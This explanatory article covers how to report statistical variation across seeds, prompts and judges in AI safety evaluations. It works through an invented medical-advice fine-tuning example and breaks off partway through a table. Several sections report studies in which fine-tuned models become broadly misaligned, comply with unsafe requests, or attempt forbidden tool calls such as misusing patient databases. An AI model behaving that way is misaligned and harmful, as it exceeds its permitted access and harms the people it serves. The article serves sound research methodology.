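# Reporting variation across random seeds and prompts in AI safety experiments

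## What an error bar on a language model test measures

AI safety researchers run experiments on language models to find out how often a model behaves harmfully and what changes that rate. Most of these experiments produce a percentage, such as the share of questions to which the model gave a harmful answer. That percentage depends partly on chance, because training a model and generating its answers both involve random choices. Repeating the experiment with another random seed (the number that starts a program's random choices) or a reworded prompt gives a different percentage, and sometimes the difference is large enough to reverse the conclusion. An error bar is a range around a result that indicates how far chance may have moved it, but the standard formula for calculating it leaves out several sources of random variation.

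In an invented example, a team wants to know whether fine-tuning a language model on bad medical advice makes it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on a small set of examples. As a control, the team fine-tunes a second copy of the same model on good medical advice. It then asks each model 200 questions, once each, and a judge (another language model, with instructions for scoring) marks every answer as harmful or harmless. The bad-advice model gives 24 harmful answers (12%), and the control gives 14 (7%). The team trained each model once and used one prompt. Could chance alone explain the gap of 5 percentage points?

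Several things could have come out differently:

- The training seed. A new seed puts the training examples in another order, and the same recipe then yields a somewhat different model.
- The sampled answers. A language model writes by drawing one token (a word or part of a word) after another from a probability distribution, so the same question can get a harmful answer once and a harmless one the next time.
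- The questions. The team could have written 200 others that suited its purpose just as well.
- The wording of the prompt around each question.
- The judge. Another model, or the same one with other instructions, may mark borderline answers differently.
- The hardware and software that run the model, which introduce small rounding differences.

The blog post *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, adds randomness in the environment as another source of variation for models that act in a simulated or real environment.

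### Standard deviation, standard error, confidence interval

Count a harmful answer as 1 and a harmless one as 0. The bad-advice model then has 200 scores with a mean of 0.12.

The standard deviation, about 0.325 here, describes how widely individual scores spread around their mean. It would stay near that value if the team asked 2,000 questions, since the scores would still be zeros and ones in about the same proportion.

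The standard error describes how far the mean would typically move if the team repeated the experiment. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of questions. Here that is 0.325/√200 = 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points, compared with 1.8 points for the control. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the mean. That gives 7.5% to 16.5% for the bad-advice model and 3.5% to 10.5% for the control. Over many repetitions of the test, 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the true value.

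What an error bar measures depends on what counts as repeating the experiment. A team comparing two models could test the same models on new questions or train two new models, and there is no reason to expect the results to vary by the same amount in both cases.

### Questions as a sample

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) works out the statistics for one meaning of an error bar. It treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a large, unseen population of similar questions and aims to estimate the model's average score over that population. Repeating the test means drawing new questions and getting new answers from the same model.

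The score on question *i* then splits into two parts:

$$s_i = x_i + \epsilon_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the question's own mean, the average score the model would get if someone asked it that question endlessly. The second part, $\epsilon_i$, is the noise from having sampled one particular answer, and it averages out to zero. If the bad-advice model answers some question harmfully 30% of the time, $x_i$ is 0.3, and a single answer scores either 1 (noise of +0.7) or 0 (noise of −0.3). The variance of the test average, which is the square of its standard error, splits in the same way:

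$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{n}$$

with $n$ the number of questions, $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ the variance between question means, and $\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]$ the average variance of the sampling noise. To get the standard error nobody needs to know the two parts separately, because the observed spread of the scores already contains both:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2}$$

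For yes/no scores this reduces, nearly exactly, to

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\bar{s}\,(1-\bar{s})}{n}}$$

which is where the 2.3 points above come from: √(0.12 × 0.88/200). The short version holds only for yes/no scores. If the judge gives marks on a scale, it yields error bars that are too wide, a mistake Miller found in Meta's technical report on its Llama 3 models.

The idea of a population of questions is needed even though the team in the example wrote its questions rather than drawing them from one. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows why with two models that answer 100 true/false questions without any randomness. One gets 50 right and the other 52. Rerunning the test gives the same scores every time, so an error bar computed from reruns is zero. But a different set of 100 questions could easily have moved either score by 5, so 52 against 50 is not enough evidence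 that the second model is better.

Sometimes only the fixed list of questions matters. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 report from the US standards institute, therefore separates "benchmark accuracy", the score on exactly these questions, from "generalized accuracy", the score over all questions like them. Generalized accuracy needs wider intervals. On GPQA-Diamond, a science test, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A claim that bad medical advice makes a model harmful *in general* needs the wider intervals.

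### Questions that belong together

The formula assumes that the questions are independent of each other. Often they aren't. DROP, a reading test, has several questions about each passage, and a model that misreads the passage will tend to get all of them wrong. Such a group is a cluster. Miller corrects for it by adding a term:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\mathrm{clustered}} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c \sum_{i \neq j} d_{i,c}\, d_{j,c}}$$

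Here the deviation $d_{i,c}$ is the score on question *i* in cluster *c* minus the test average. The sum adds the products of the deviations for each pair of questions in the same cluster. If a model tends to get the questions in a cluster right or wrong together, these products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. The products cancel if the scores within a cluster are unrelated, which leaves the ordinary standard error.

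For Anthropic's models on the reading test DROP, the clustered error was 1.34, while the naive error was 0.44. Using about a ninth as many independent questions would also make the error three times as large. On RACE-H, another reading test, the correction made little difference (0.51 against 0.46), so no fixed factor can convert naive errors into clustered ones.

Safety researchers face this problem when they have a language model write ten variants of each of ten scenarios. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect with school mathematics problems. The standard deviation of the score across draws was 2.7 points when the 100 problems came from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points when they were 10 variants each of 10 templates. Ordinary 95% intervals were just as narrow in the second case, but contained the true value only 51% of the time.

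Clustering the standard errors afterwards only partly fixes the problem when there are few clusters. Resampling whole templates, which serves the same purpose as Miller's correction, raised Qiu's coverage to 85%. For 40 programming tasks from two code repositories, the same method reached 53%, because two repositories give almost no information about how much repositories differ. Qiu got better results by using *earlier* data to estimate ρ, the correlation between problems from the same source, and multiplying the ordinary standard error by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of problems per source. For the ten-by-ten design, ρ was about 0.74 and the factor was 2.8. On the concentrated designs, intervals widened this way covered the truth 93% to 98% of the time. An easier remedy is to write more scenarios and fewer variants.

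### More answers per question, and the temptation of temperature 0

A team that has run out of good questions can still reduce the sampling noise by asking each question $K$ times and using the average as that question's score. This shrinks the noise part of the variance to $\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]/K$ but leaves the variance between questions unchanged.

Miller works this out for yes/no scores where the question means take all values between 0 and 1 equally often. The variance between questions is then 1/12 and the average noise variance 1/6, so two thirds of the total comes from sampling answers. With K answers per question the total falls to

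$$\frac{1 + 2/K}{3}$$

of its single-answer value. Two answers bring it down to two thirds and four answers to a half. Six bring it to four ninths, and no number of answers gets it below one third. In standard errors the gain looks smaller still, since even endless resampling removes only about 42%.

The averaging has to come before the formula. Suppose the team collects 10 answers to each of its 200 questions and treats them as 2,000 independent results. For a rate of 12% it will report a standard error of 0.7 points. That would be right only if every question were equally likely to produce a harmful answer. If each question always produced the same answer, the extra 1,800 answers would be worthless and the error would still be 2.3 points. The truth lies somewhere between, and the formula finds it when the team feeds in 200 question averages. (For tests where the answer is a single token,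 there is a neater way: read off the probability that the model assigns to that token, and the sampling noise is gone.)

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, unless the researcher wants to study the model's behaviour at the lower temperature. Temperature controls how much chance enters into the choice of each token; at 0 the model always takes the most probable one. If the questions are true/false with one-token answers, a question that the model used to get right 60% of the time becomes one it always gets right at temperature 0, and a 40% question becomes one it always gets wrong. In Miller's uniform example, this triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4, which equals the earlier total variance with a single answer per question. The total noise in that example therefore stays the same, but it now all comes from differences between questions, which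 resampling cannot reduce. Wang saw the same shift in real data. On CRUXEval, a test of code understanding, the total noise was about equal at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8, but most of it came from the questions at 0.2 and from the answers at 0.8.

Temperature 0 can also change the average score. If the mean scores on individual questions are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, it raises the expected score from 67% to 75%. This seems the worse of the two problems for safety tests. A model that gives a harmful one-token answer to some question 20% of the time never gives it at temperature 0, so the results miss the behaviour the team was looking for.

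Setting the temperature to 0 does not make the answers repeatable either. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes sending a large Qwen model the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The answers differed because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the last digits of the result, and that order depends on how many requests the server is handling. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a difference in the last digits can change which one the model picks, and everything after that point can differ. With code that keeps the order fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical, but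 the model ran more slowly.

Rounding can affect scores as well as phrasing. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. On AIME'24, a small set of competition problems, one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy varied across the 12 set-ups with a standard deviation of 9 points in a common 16-bit number format, but did not vary in 32-bit arithmetic. On the larger MATH500, the 16-bit standard deviation was about 1 point. Du and Khan (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, switched between two 16-bit formats on identical hardware and got different outputs on 49% to 100% of prompts, depending on the model and the test.

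### Comparing two models question by question

The team in the example cares about the gap between its two models more than about either percentage. The obvious standard error for a difference combines the two separate errors:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2}$$

If two models' scores differ by 5 points and have independent standard errors of 2.3 and 1.8 points, the standard error of the difference is √(2.3² + 1.8²) ≈ 2.9 points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is then −0.7 to 10.7 points. This interval includes zero, so the difference could be due to chance.

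But both models answered the same 200 questions, and this calculation ignores it. Some questions invite harmful answers from any model. A paired comparison takes the difference between the two scores on each question and computes the standard error of those differences, which removes whatever difficulty the models share. Written with the correlation *r* between the two models' question scores, it is

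$$\mathrm{SE}_{\mathrm{paired}} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2 - 2\,r\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B}$$

Miller illustrates this with two made-up models on MATH, a set of 5,000 mathematics problems. The models score 65.5% and 63.0%, with standard errors of 0.7 points each and a correlation of 0.5. The unpaired standard error of the difference is √(0.49 + 0.49) = 1.0 point, and the paired standard error is √(0.49 + 0.49 − 0.49) = 0.7 points. Getting the same improvement without pairing would take twice as many questions.

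Suppose that in the medical-advice case both models gave harmful answers to 10 questions, only the bad-advice model did on another 14, and only the control did on another 4. The correlation is again about 0.5. The paired standard error is 2.1 points and the interval runs from 0.9 to 9.1, which excludes zero. Pairing the same answers makes a previously inconclusive difference barely significant, and it only requires keeping the question-level scores.

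Correlations of this size are realistic. *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), Anthropic's summary of the paper for a wider public, puts them between 0.3 and 0.7 for leading models on popular tests. The correlation may well be higher between two copies of one model with different fine-tuning. Pairing also works well with averaging over repeated answers. Wang found that once pairing has removed the noise from shared difficulty, most of the remaining noise usually comes from sampling the answers, which averaging reduces. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, he estimates that two typical models with scores near 50% must differ by 11 points to reach conventional significance in an unpaired test, by 8 in a paired test, and by 2 to 4 with both pairing and averaging. All his data come from tests with right and wrong answers, so the exact numbers can't be assumed to hold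 for harmfulness ratings.

### Small samples and rates near zero

The intervals so far rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), which states that the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve, whatever the single results look like. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that tests with fewer than a few hundred questions are often too small for this. They simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions for models whose true score they knew, and counted how often the interval contained that score. The nominal 95% intervals contained it 92.5% of the time at 100 questions, and less often with fewer questions. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data many times, also fell short of 95%.

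The 92.5% coverage, slightly below the intended 95%, is an average over true scores from 0 to 100%. The formula fails near zero, where safety researchers often work. Suppose a model gives harmful answers 2% of the time and a team asks it 100 questions. In 13% of such tests, the model gives no harmful answers. The formula then gives √(0 × 1/100) = 0, so the interval has zero width and contains only the wrong value, 0%.

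Take 0 harmful answers in 50. The standard error is zero, which suggests that the model is certainly harmless. An exact calculation asks instead how high the true rate could be before a clean record became implausible. A model with a harmful rate of *p* gets through 50 questions without a harmful answer with probability $(1-p)^{50}$. Setting this to 2.5%, the share that a two-sided 95% interval leaves at each end, gives

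$$p = 1 - 0.025^{1/50} \approx 7.1\%$$

So the 95% interval for zero failures in 50 questions runs from 0 to about 7%. The control in the medical-advice case had a failure rate of 7%, so a model just like it could show no failures on a 50-question test. The common shortcut of dividing 3 by the number of questions gives an upper limit of 6%, which is slightly lower because the shortcut puts the whole 5% error probability at one end of the interval instead of splitting it between both.

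For routine use Bowyer and colleagues prefer two other intervals, because the exact one tends to be wider than necessary. The Wilson interval computes the spread at each candidate rate instead of at the observed one, and keeps the candidates that are compatible with the data:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

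The other method is Bayesian. It starts by treating all rates as equally likely, then updates on the results. If *h* of *n* answers are harmful, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + *h*, 1 + *n* − *h*), and the interval is its middle 95%. For 0 in 50, the upper end is 7.1% with the Wilson method and 7.0% with the Bayesian one. For the control's 14 in 200, Wilson gives 4.2% to 11.4%, where the standard formula gave 3.5% to 10.5%. The Wilson and Bayesian methods each take a line or two of code.

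Bowyer and colleagues' objection also applies to clustered questions and paired comparisons. With clustered questions, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size. In small paired comparisons, coverage was far too low for all the non-Bayesian methods. There they recommend a Bayesian model that includes the pairing, and accept one that ignores it as a simpler substitute. The paired result in the medical-advice case is therefore worth rechecking, since it rests on the 18 questions where the models differed, which split 14 to 4. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least that lopsided would occur about 3% of the time, so the result holds up under this check. There is no number of questions at which the standard formula suddenly becomes safe, and Bowyer and colleagues don't name one. They argue that the alternatives do no worse in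 large samples, so there is little reason to risk using the formula.

### One model, one prompt

All these methods estimate random error from the differences between questions. The training seed, the prompt wording and the judge are the same for every question. If the team happened to use a seed that produced an unusually harmful model, all 200 scores shift in the same direction, and their spread does not show the shift. Asking more questions only narrows the interval around the value for that one set-up.

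Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, showed how this can make intervals less reliable as data is added. He had three judge models score 4,676 comparisons between pairs of chatbot answers, each with five prompt wordings, and treated the mean over all fifteen combinations as the true value. Intervals from a single judge and wording had reasonable coverage with 100 comparisons, but only 78% coverage with 2,000, because they narrowed around the wrong value.

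The interval of 0.9 to 9.1 points in the medical-advice case therefore applies only to these two trained models and this one prompt. It does not account for how the gap might change if the team trained both models again with a new seed or reworded the prompt.

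## Repeating the training with different random seeds

To find out how much a result depends on the training seed, a team has to repeat the training with other seeds. Much of the early evidence on how large this effect can be comes from deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns a task by trial and error from a numerical reward.

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, used the TRPO algorithm to teach a simulated robot, HalfCheetah, to run. They ran the training ten times, changing only the seed, then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves (reward plotted against training time) in each group. The two average curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. A t-test, which compares the difference between two means with its standard error, gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016. The p-value is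 the probability of a difference at least this large if there is no true difference.

Both figures are averages over the whole training curve. In a single test of the ten final scores, a t of −9.09 would mean a p-value of about 0.00002. The way the runs were grouped also matters, because there are 126 ways to split ten runs into two fives, and some, such as the five best against the five worst, will always look very different. The published paper doesn't explain how the runs were split, but in the supplement to the 2017 preprint of *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* the team writes that it divided them at random. The same t and p appear in an earlier paper from the group, *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2017). That paper examines whether such a difference is possible and shows one random split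 for each of two robots. On the second robot, Hopper, p was 0.18. The t of −9.09 therefore shows that seeds alone can produce a convincing difference, but not how often they do.

In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) measured how often statistical tests find a difference between two groups of runs of the same algorithm. In their first example, two groups of five runs differed with p = 0.031. They then took 42 runs of one algorithm, repeatedly drew two groups at random, and counted how many pairs tested as different. With five runs per group, Welch's t-test (a version that allows the groups to have unequal spreads) gave a false alarm slightly more often than the intended 5% of the time. A test based on the bootstrap did so about 10% of the time. Welch's t-test therefore keeps the false alarm rate close to 5% even with five runs per group. The bigger problem at the time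 was that few papers in the field used statistical tests at all.

Some papers have reported only their best runs. Henderson and colleagues criticise this practice and list examples, including one paper that reported its top five runs and another that reported its top two or three. Islam and colleagues found that a widely used code library contained a script for searching for the best seed. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten is 1.54 above it, so the bias grows with the number of runs. A team that compares its own best run out of five with a rival's average will therefore see an average "improvement" of 1.16 standard deviations even when the two methods are identical. The same bias arises when a safety team trains five models and presents the most harmful one as typical.

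### Replaying an experiment from 100 runs

In 2021, researchers still usually did three or five runs on Atari 100k, a test that gives an algorithm two to three hours of play on each of 26 Atari games. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, ran five published algorithms 100 times each on all 26 games. To simulate the usual experiment, they drew a small set of an algorithm's 100 runs at random, with replacement, and calculated the score that a paper would have reported from it. They repeated this 100,000 times. The spread of the resulting scores shows how much a published score can vary by chance.

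Researchers usually reported a median score. They rescaled the points in each game so that random play scored 0 and an average human scored 1, averaged each game's scores over the runs, and took the median of the 26 averages. Many believed that 20 or 30 runs were enough for this. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that it takes 50 to 100, and few projects can do that many. They also compared one algorithm with a copy of itself whose scores they had inflated. Using medians, they needed 25 runs to establish a 25% improvement and 100 runs to establish a 10% improvement.

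The median is part of the problem because it depends on the one or two games in the middle of the ranking. An algorithm could score zero on nearly half the games without changing it. Agarwal and colleagues instead recommend the interquartile mean, which pools the scores from all runs on all games, discards the lowest and highest quarter, and averages the rest. One extreme score can't dominate this average as it can an ordinary mean, and because half of the scores contribute, it varies much less between sets of runs than the median does.

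The error bar comes from a stratified bootstrap. For each game, a program draws, with replacement, as many runs as that game originally had. It then computes the interquartile mean of the resampled runs from all games together. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results forms the interval. In a check against 200 runs of one algorithm, the method worked well from about ten runs, but with three runs the intervals were too narrow. Resampling three runs can't produce values that those runs missed, and it underestimates the variance of a plain mean by a third on average.

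Safety researchers can't copy this method directly. The Atari bootstrap gets its strength from 26 games, while a fine-tuning experiment often yields one harmfulness rate per training run, so three seeds give three numbers. Colas and colleagues advise against the bootstrap below 20 runs and prefer the t-test. The matching interval is

$$\bar{x} \pm t_{n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean over *n* training runs and *s* is the standard deviation between runs. The multiplier $t_{n-1}$ replaces the familiar 1.96 and allows for the fact that a few runs give only a rough idea of *s*. It is 2.8 for five runs, 4.3 for three and 12.7 for two.

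Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting confidence intervals instead of the significance tests that Henderson and colleagues had called for, because a test gives only a yes or a no and people misread both. When a result is not significant, there may still be an effect that the experiment was too small to find. With enough data, any difference becomes significant, even one too small to matter. A confidence interval shows which sizes of effect are compatible with the data. Agarwal and colleagues also reject having everyone use the same seed, which makes a result easier to reproduce but doesn't show whether it would hold with another seed.

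### Harmfulness after ordinary fine-tuning

Fine-tuning runs all start from the same finished model, so they may vary less across seeds than reinforcement learning from scratch. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tested the stability of fine-tuning on two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B. They fine-tuned each model on two collections of harmless questions and answers, with five seeds per combination, and saved the model after each of five passes through the data. They then gave every saved version 440 unsafe requests and recorded the share it fulfilled.

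Fine-tuning raised that share substantially in all of these cases, whatever the seed, but the size of the rise varied between seeds. The largest gap was for Llama after four passes through one of the collections, where the score was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. Fraser and colleagues ran these tests at temperature 0.7, so the gap includes some noise from sampling the answers. On 440 questions, that noise has a standard deviation of at most 2 points, so it probably explains only part of the 9-point gap.

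A team that wanted to know *whether* harmless fine-tuning weakens these two models would have got the right answer from any single seed. A team that wanted to compare two countermeasures, one of which lowers the score by 5 points more than the other, could easily have picked the wrong one. The study contains a real example of a small effect getting lost. The Llama models were more harmful on average at temperature 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges over the five seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with one model might have concluded the opposite. (The rise in harmfulness isn't universal either. When the team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, harmfulness fell, which they attribute to safeguards in the company's fine-tuning service.)

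The seed also affects some measurements more than others. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which is not a safety study, describes three runs, each with a different seed, that fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. Accuracy varied by 7.7 points across the seeds, a larger difference than any change to the data or the recipe had produced, but all three models wrote their reasoning entirely in Greek.

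### Twelve models, two seeds

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, studied emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can appear after fine-tuning a model on a narrow task. They fine-tuned 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters separately on insecure code and, as a control, on secure code, using two seeds (100 and 200) for each. Each trained model completed 240 sentence openings, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", three times each, and a judge scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. The effect is the control's mean score minus that of the insecure-code model, so a positive effect means that training on insecure code lowered alignment.

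They call the effect consistent if it is significant on both seeds. Two models passed, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, and the paper's headline result is that only 2 of 12 open models show consistent emergent misalignment. Three more showed it on seed 200 only. If Schreiber and Goldstein had used seed 100 alone, they would have found 2 affected models, and with seed 200 alone they would have found 5. (They write in the text that six models never showed the effect but count seven in the main table. The seventh seems to be Llama-3.1-8B, which has no result for seed 200.)

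If the insecure code had no effect and the seed made no difference, a model would pass the "both seeds" rule in the harmful direction by luck only about once in 1,600 times. But the rule is easy to fail. Llama-3.1-70B counts as inconsistent because its effect of +0.99 on seed 100 had a p-value of 0.051, even though its effect on seed 200 was +2.06. The following calculations are not Schreiber and Goldstein's, but they use the effects and p-values from the paper's appendix.

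A p-value of 0.051 for an effect of 0.99 implies a standard error of about 0.51. If the standard error on seed 200 was similar, the gap of 1.07 between the two seeds has a standard error of 0.72, and a gap that large would occur about 14% of the time if the seeds did not really differ. The same calculation for the other two "inconsistent" models gives 49% and 7%. A result that is significant on one seed and not on the other therefore doesn't show that the seeds differ. If Llama-3.1-70B had the same true effect of 1.5 points on every seed, noise from the questions and answers alone would still make the effect significant on exactly one of two seeds about a quarter of the time.

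Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct shows the clearest sign of a real seed difference, although the rule classifies it as "no effect". It scored +0.33 on seed 100 and −0.37 on seed 200, where the control was significantly more misaligned. By the same method, a gap that large would arise by chance about 0.5% of the time, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests because any of the 11 models could have produced such a gap.

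Averaging the two seeds and computing an interval hardly works for a single model, because two runs give almost no information about the spread between runs. The two effects for Llama-3.1-70B have a mean of 1.53 and a standard deviation of 0.76. With the multiplier of 12.7, the interval is 1.5 ± 6.8, on a scale that only goes from 0 to 10.

If the spread across seeds is the same for all five models that showed an effect on at least one seed, their ten results can be pooled to estimate it, which gives a standard deviation of 0.66. The multiplier then drops to 2.6, and each mean gets an interval of ± 1.2. In the table, bold marks the effects that were significant on their own seed.

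| Model | Seed 100 | Seed 200 | Mean | Interval from the model's own two runs | Interval with pooled spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | **+3.06** | **+4.42** | 3.74 | −4.9 to 12.4 | 2.5 to 4.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | **+1.02** | **+1.21** | 1.12 | −0.1 to 2.3 | −0.1 to 2.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.99 | **+2.06** | 1.53 | −5.3 to 8.3 | 0.3 to 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | +1.34 | **+2.29** | 1.82 | −4.2 to 7.9 | 0.6 to 3.0 |
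| Qwen3-30B-Base | +0.34 | **+1.00** | 0.67 | −3.5 to 4.9 | −0.5 to 1.9 |

With the pooled spread, the "inconsistent" Llama-3.1-70B is clear of zero and the "consistent" Qwen3-235B is not.

This isn't a corrected list of affected models, because it assumes that all five models vary equally from run to run. Two runs per model can't confirm that, and the raw gaps between seeds range from 0.19 for Qwen3-235B to 1.36 for DeepSeek-V3.1. The five models are also in the table because they showed an effect, and selecting models that way tends to exaggerate their means. Pooling all 11 models with two results narrows the interval to ± 0.83, which then excludes zero for Qwen3-235B as well. The result for Qwen3-235B therefore depends on a debatable choice of which models to pool, while the interval for Llama-3.1-70B excludes zero either way.

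That affects one of the paper's conclusions. Schreiber and Goldstein report that consistent emergent misalignment occurred only in models above 200 billion parameters, and they suggest a threshold. Llama-3.1-70B is well below that size and is excluded only because of the "both seeds" rule. Their other evidence on size doesn't depend on the rule. The correlation of 0.67 between size and effect uses the average over seeds. It rose to 0.90 when they trained the models on reckless medical advice, which produced significant misalignment in all 12 models.

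### How many runs an effect of a given size needs

Henderson and colleagues wrote that they could not recommend a specific number of runs and pointed to power analysis. Power is the probability that an experiment of a given size will detect a true effect, and researchers usually aim for 80%. The number of training runs needed then depends on *d*, the size of the effect divided by the standard deviation between runs. For each of two conditions it is roughly

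$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

where 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. With few runs the true number is one or two higher, because the team has to estimate the spread from the same runs. An effect of one between-run standard deviation takes about 17 runs per condition, and an effect of two takes about 6. Half a standard deviation takes 64.

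In the invented medical-advice experiment, the gap between the two models was 5 percentage points. If the standard deviation of harm rates across training runs were 5 points, the team would need to train about 17 models on bad advice and 17 on good advice. If it were 2.5 points, 6 of each would be enough.

Three runs are common in current work. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), for example, reports the mean of three seeds for each experiment unless it states otherwise. A comparison with three runs per condition has 80% power only for effects of about three standard deviations. Some misalignment effects may well be that large, in which case three runs are enough. Three runs were far too few for the accuracy effects in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*. The paper estimates that it would need about 11 seeds per condition to detect its largest effect, 6.3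 points, and about 40 to detect an effect of 3.2 points. These numbers correspond to 90% power.

Schreiber and Goldstein's design needs fewer seeds, because each seed by itself gives a difference between an insecure-code model and its control. With the pooled standard deviation of 0.66, detecting a one-point effect with 80% power would take about six seeds per model.

All these numbers depend on the standard deviation between runs, which a small pilot study estimates poorly. Colas and colleagues calculate that detecting an effect of 0.9 standard deviations takes 17 runs per condition in a one-sided test. With only moderately bad luck, a five-run pilot could underestimate the standard deviation by 40%, and a team relying on it would plan for 7 runs per condition. Colas and colleagues recommend a pilot of at least 20 runs, which is feasible for a simulated robot but hardly realistic for a large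 language model. An estimate from three runs is very uncertain. In the Greek experiment, the estimated standard deviation was 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7.

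## Varying the wording of the prompts and the judge's instructions

The wording of a prompt can change a result even when the model stays the same, and a team can test this without training anything again. Papers call the effect prompt sensitivity, but they use that name for three different things. In the medical-advice experiment they would be:

- Rewording. The team puts the same 200 questions in other words, or gives the judge the same definition of harm in other words.
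- A change of instruction. The team tells the model to put safety first, or tells the judge to be stricter.
- The choice of questions. The team asks about other subjects.

Rewording is the only change that produces noise a team should average over. Changing the instruction itself creates a new condition with its own result, and the choice of questions determines what the percentage measures.

### What counts as a rewording

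Messing requires prompt variants to share the task or scoring rules, the inserted content, the answer format, the amount of reasoning and the scoring method. In his own data on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings, and wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the estimated score. A fifth wording did not meet the requirements because it left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many answers broke off partway. If Messing had marked those answers wrong, the share of variance due to wording would have risen to 70%.

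Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, deliberately varied the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model). They gave six models access to tools such as patient databases and tried to get the models to misuse them. They tested each model under three system prompts: a neutral one, one that told it to check whether each action was authorised, and one that urged it to use its tools freely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted no forbidden tool call in 80%, 95% and 74% of the tests respectively, a range of 21 points. For GPT-5.2 the shares were 31%, 73% and 16%, a range of 57 points. GPT-5.2's three results average 40%, which doesn't describe its behaviour under any of the three prompts.

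Cartagena and Teixeira also wrote each request in two versions, one naming the tools and the other giving only the goal. This change is closer to a rewording, and it made a significant difference only for GPT-5.2, by 10 points. That figure is an average over six subject areas, and the effect went in both directions. Naming the tools led to 21 to 29 points more forbidden calls in three of the areas and 19 points fewer in human resources.

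Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) compared the two kinds of change directly in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* Their judges read records of an AI agent's actions and applied a written safety policy. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one flipped 32% to 71% of the verdicts, almost all from unsafe to safe. Three annotators first confirmed that each reworded version kept the same scope, exceptions and threshold. These rewordings flipped at most 9.1% more verdicts than repeating the identical prompt did. By these figures, the judges reacted much more strongly to the change of policy than to the rewordings, although Weng and colleagues conclude that judges react to both "with comparable strength".

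Repeating an identical prompt shows how often verdicts change without any rewording. GPT-5.4-mini changed 7% to 9% of its verdicts after a rewording, but it also changed 6.8% when the prompt stayed the same.

### Rewording the judge's instructions

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected one answer from each of six models to 400 harmful requests and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge all the answers under 12 different prompts. The prompts shared one definition of harm. Half told the judge to assess an answer claim by claim and half to assess it as a whole; half gave it the persona of an experienced safety expert and half did not. Each of the four combinations came in three wordings. For the answers of DeepSeek V3, the judge reported these harmful rates:

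| Method | Persona | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim by claim | Expert | 15.3% | 13.3% | 33.3% |
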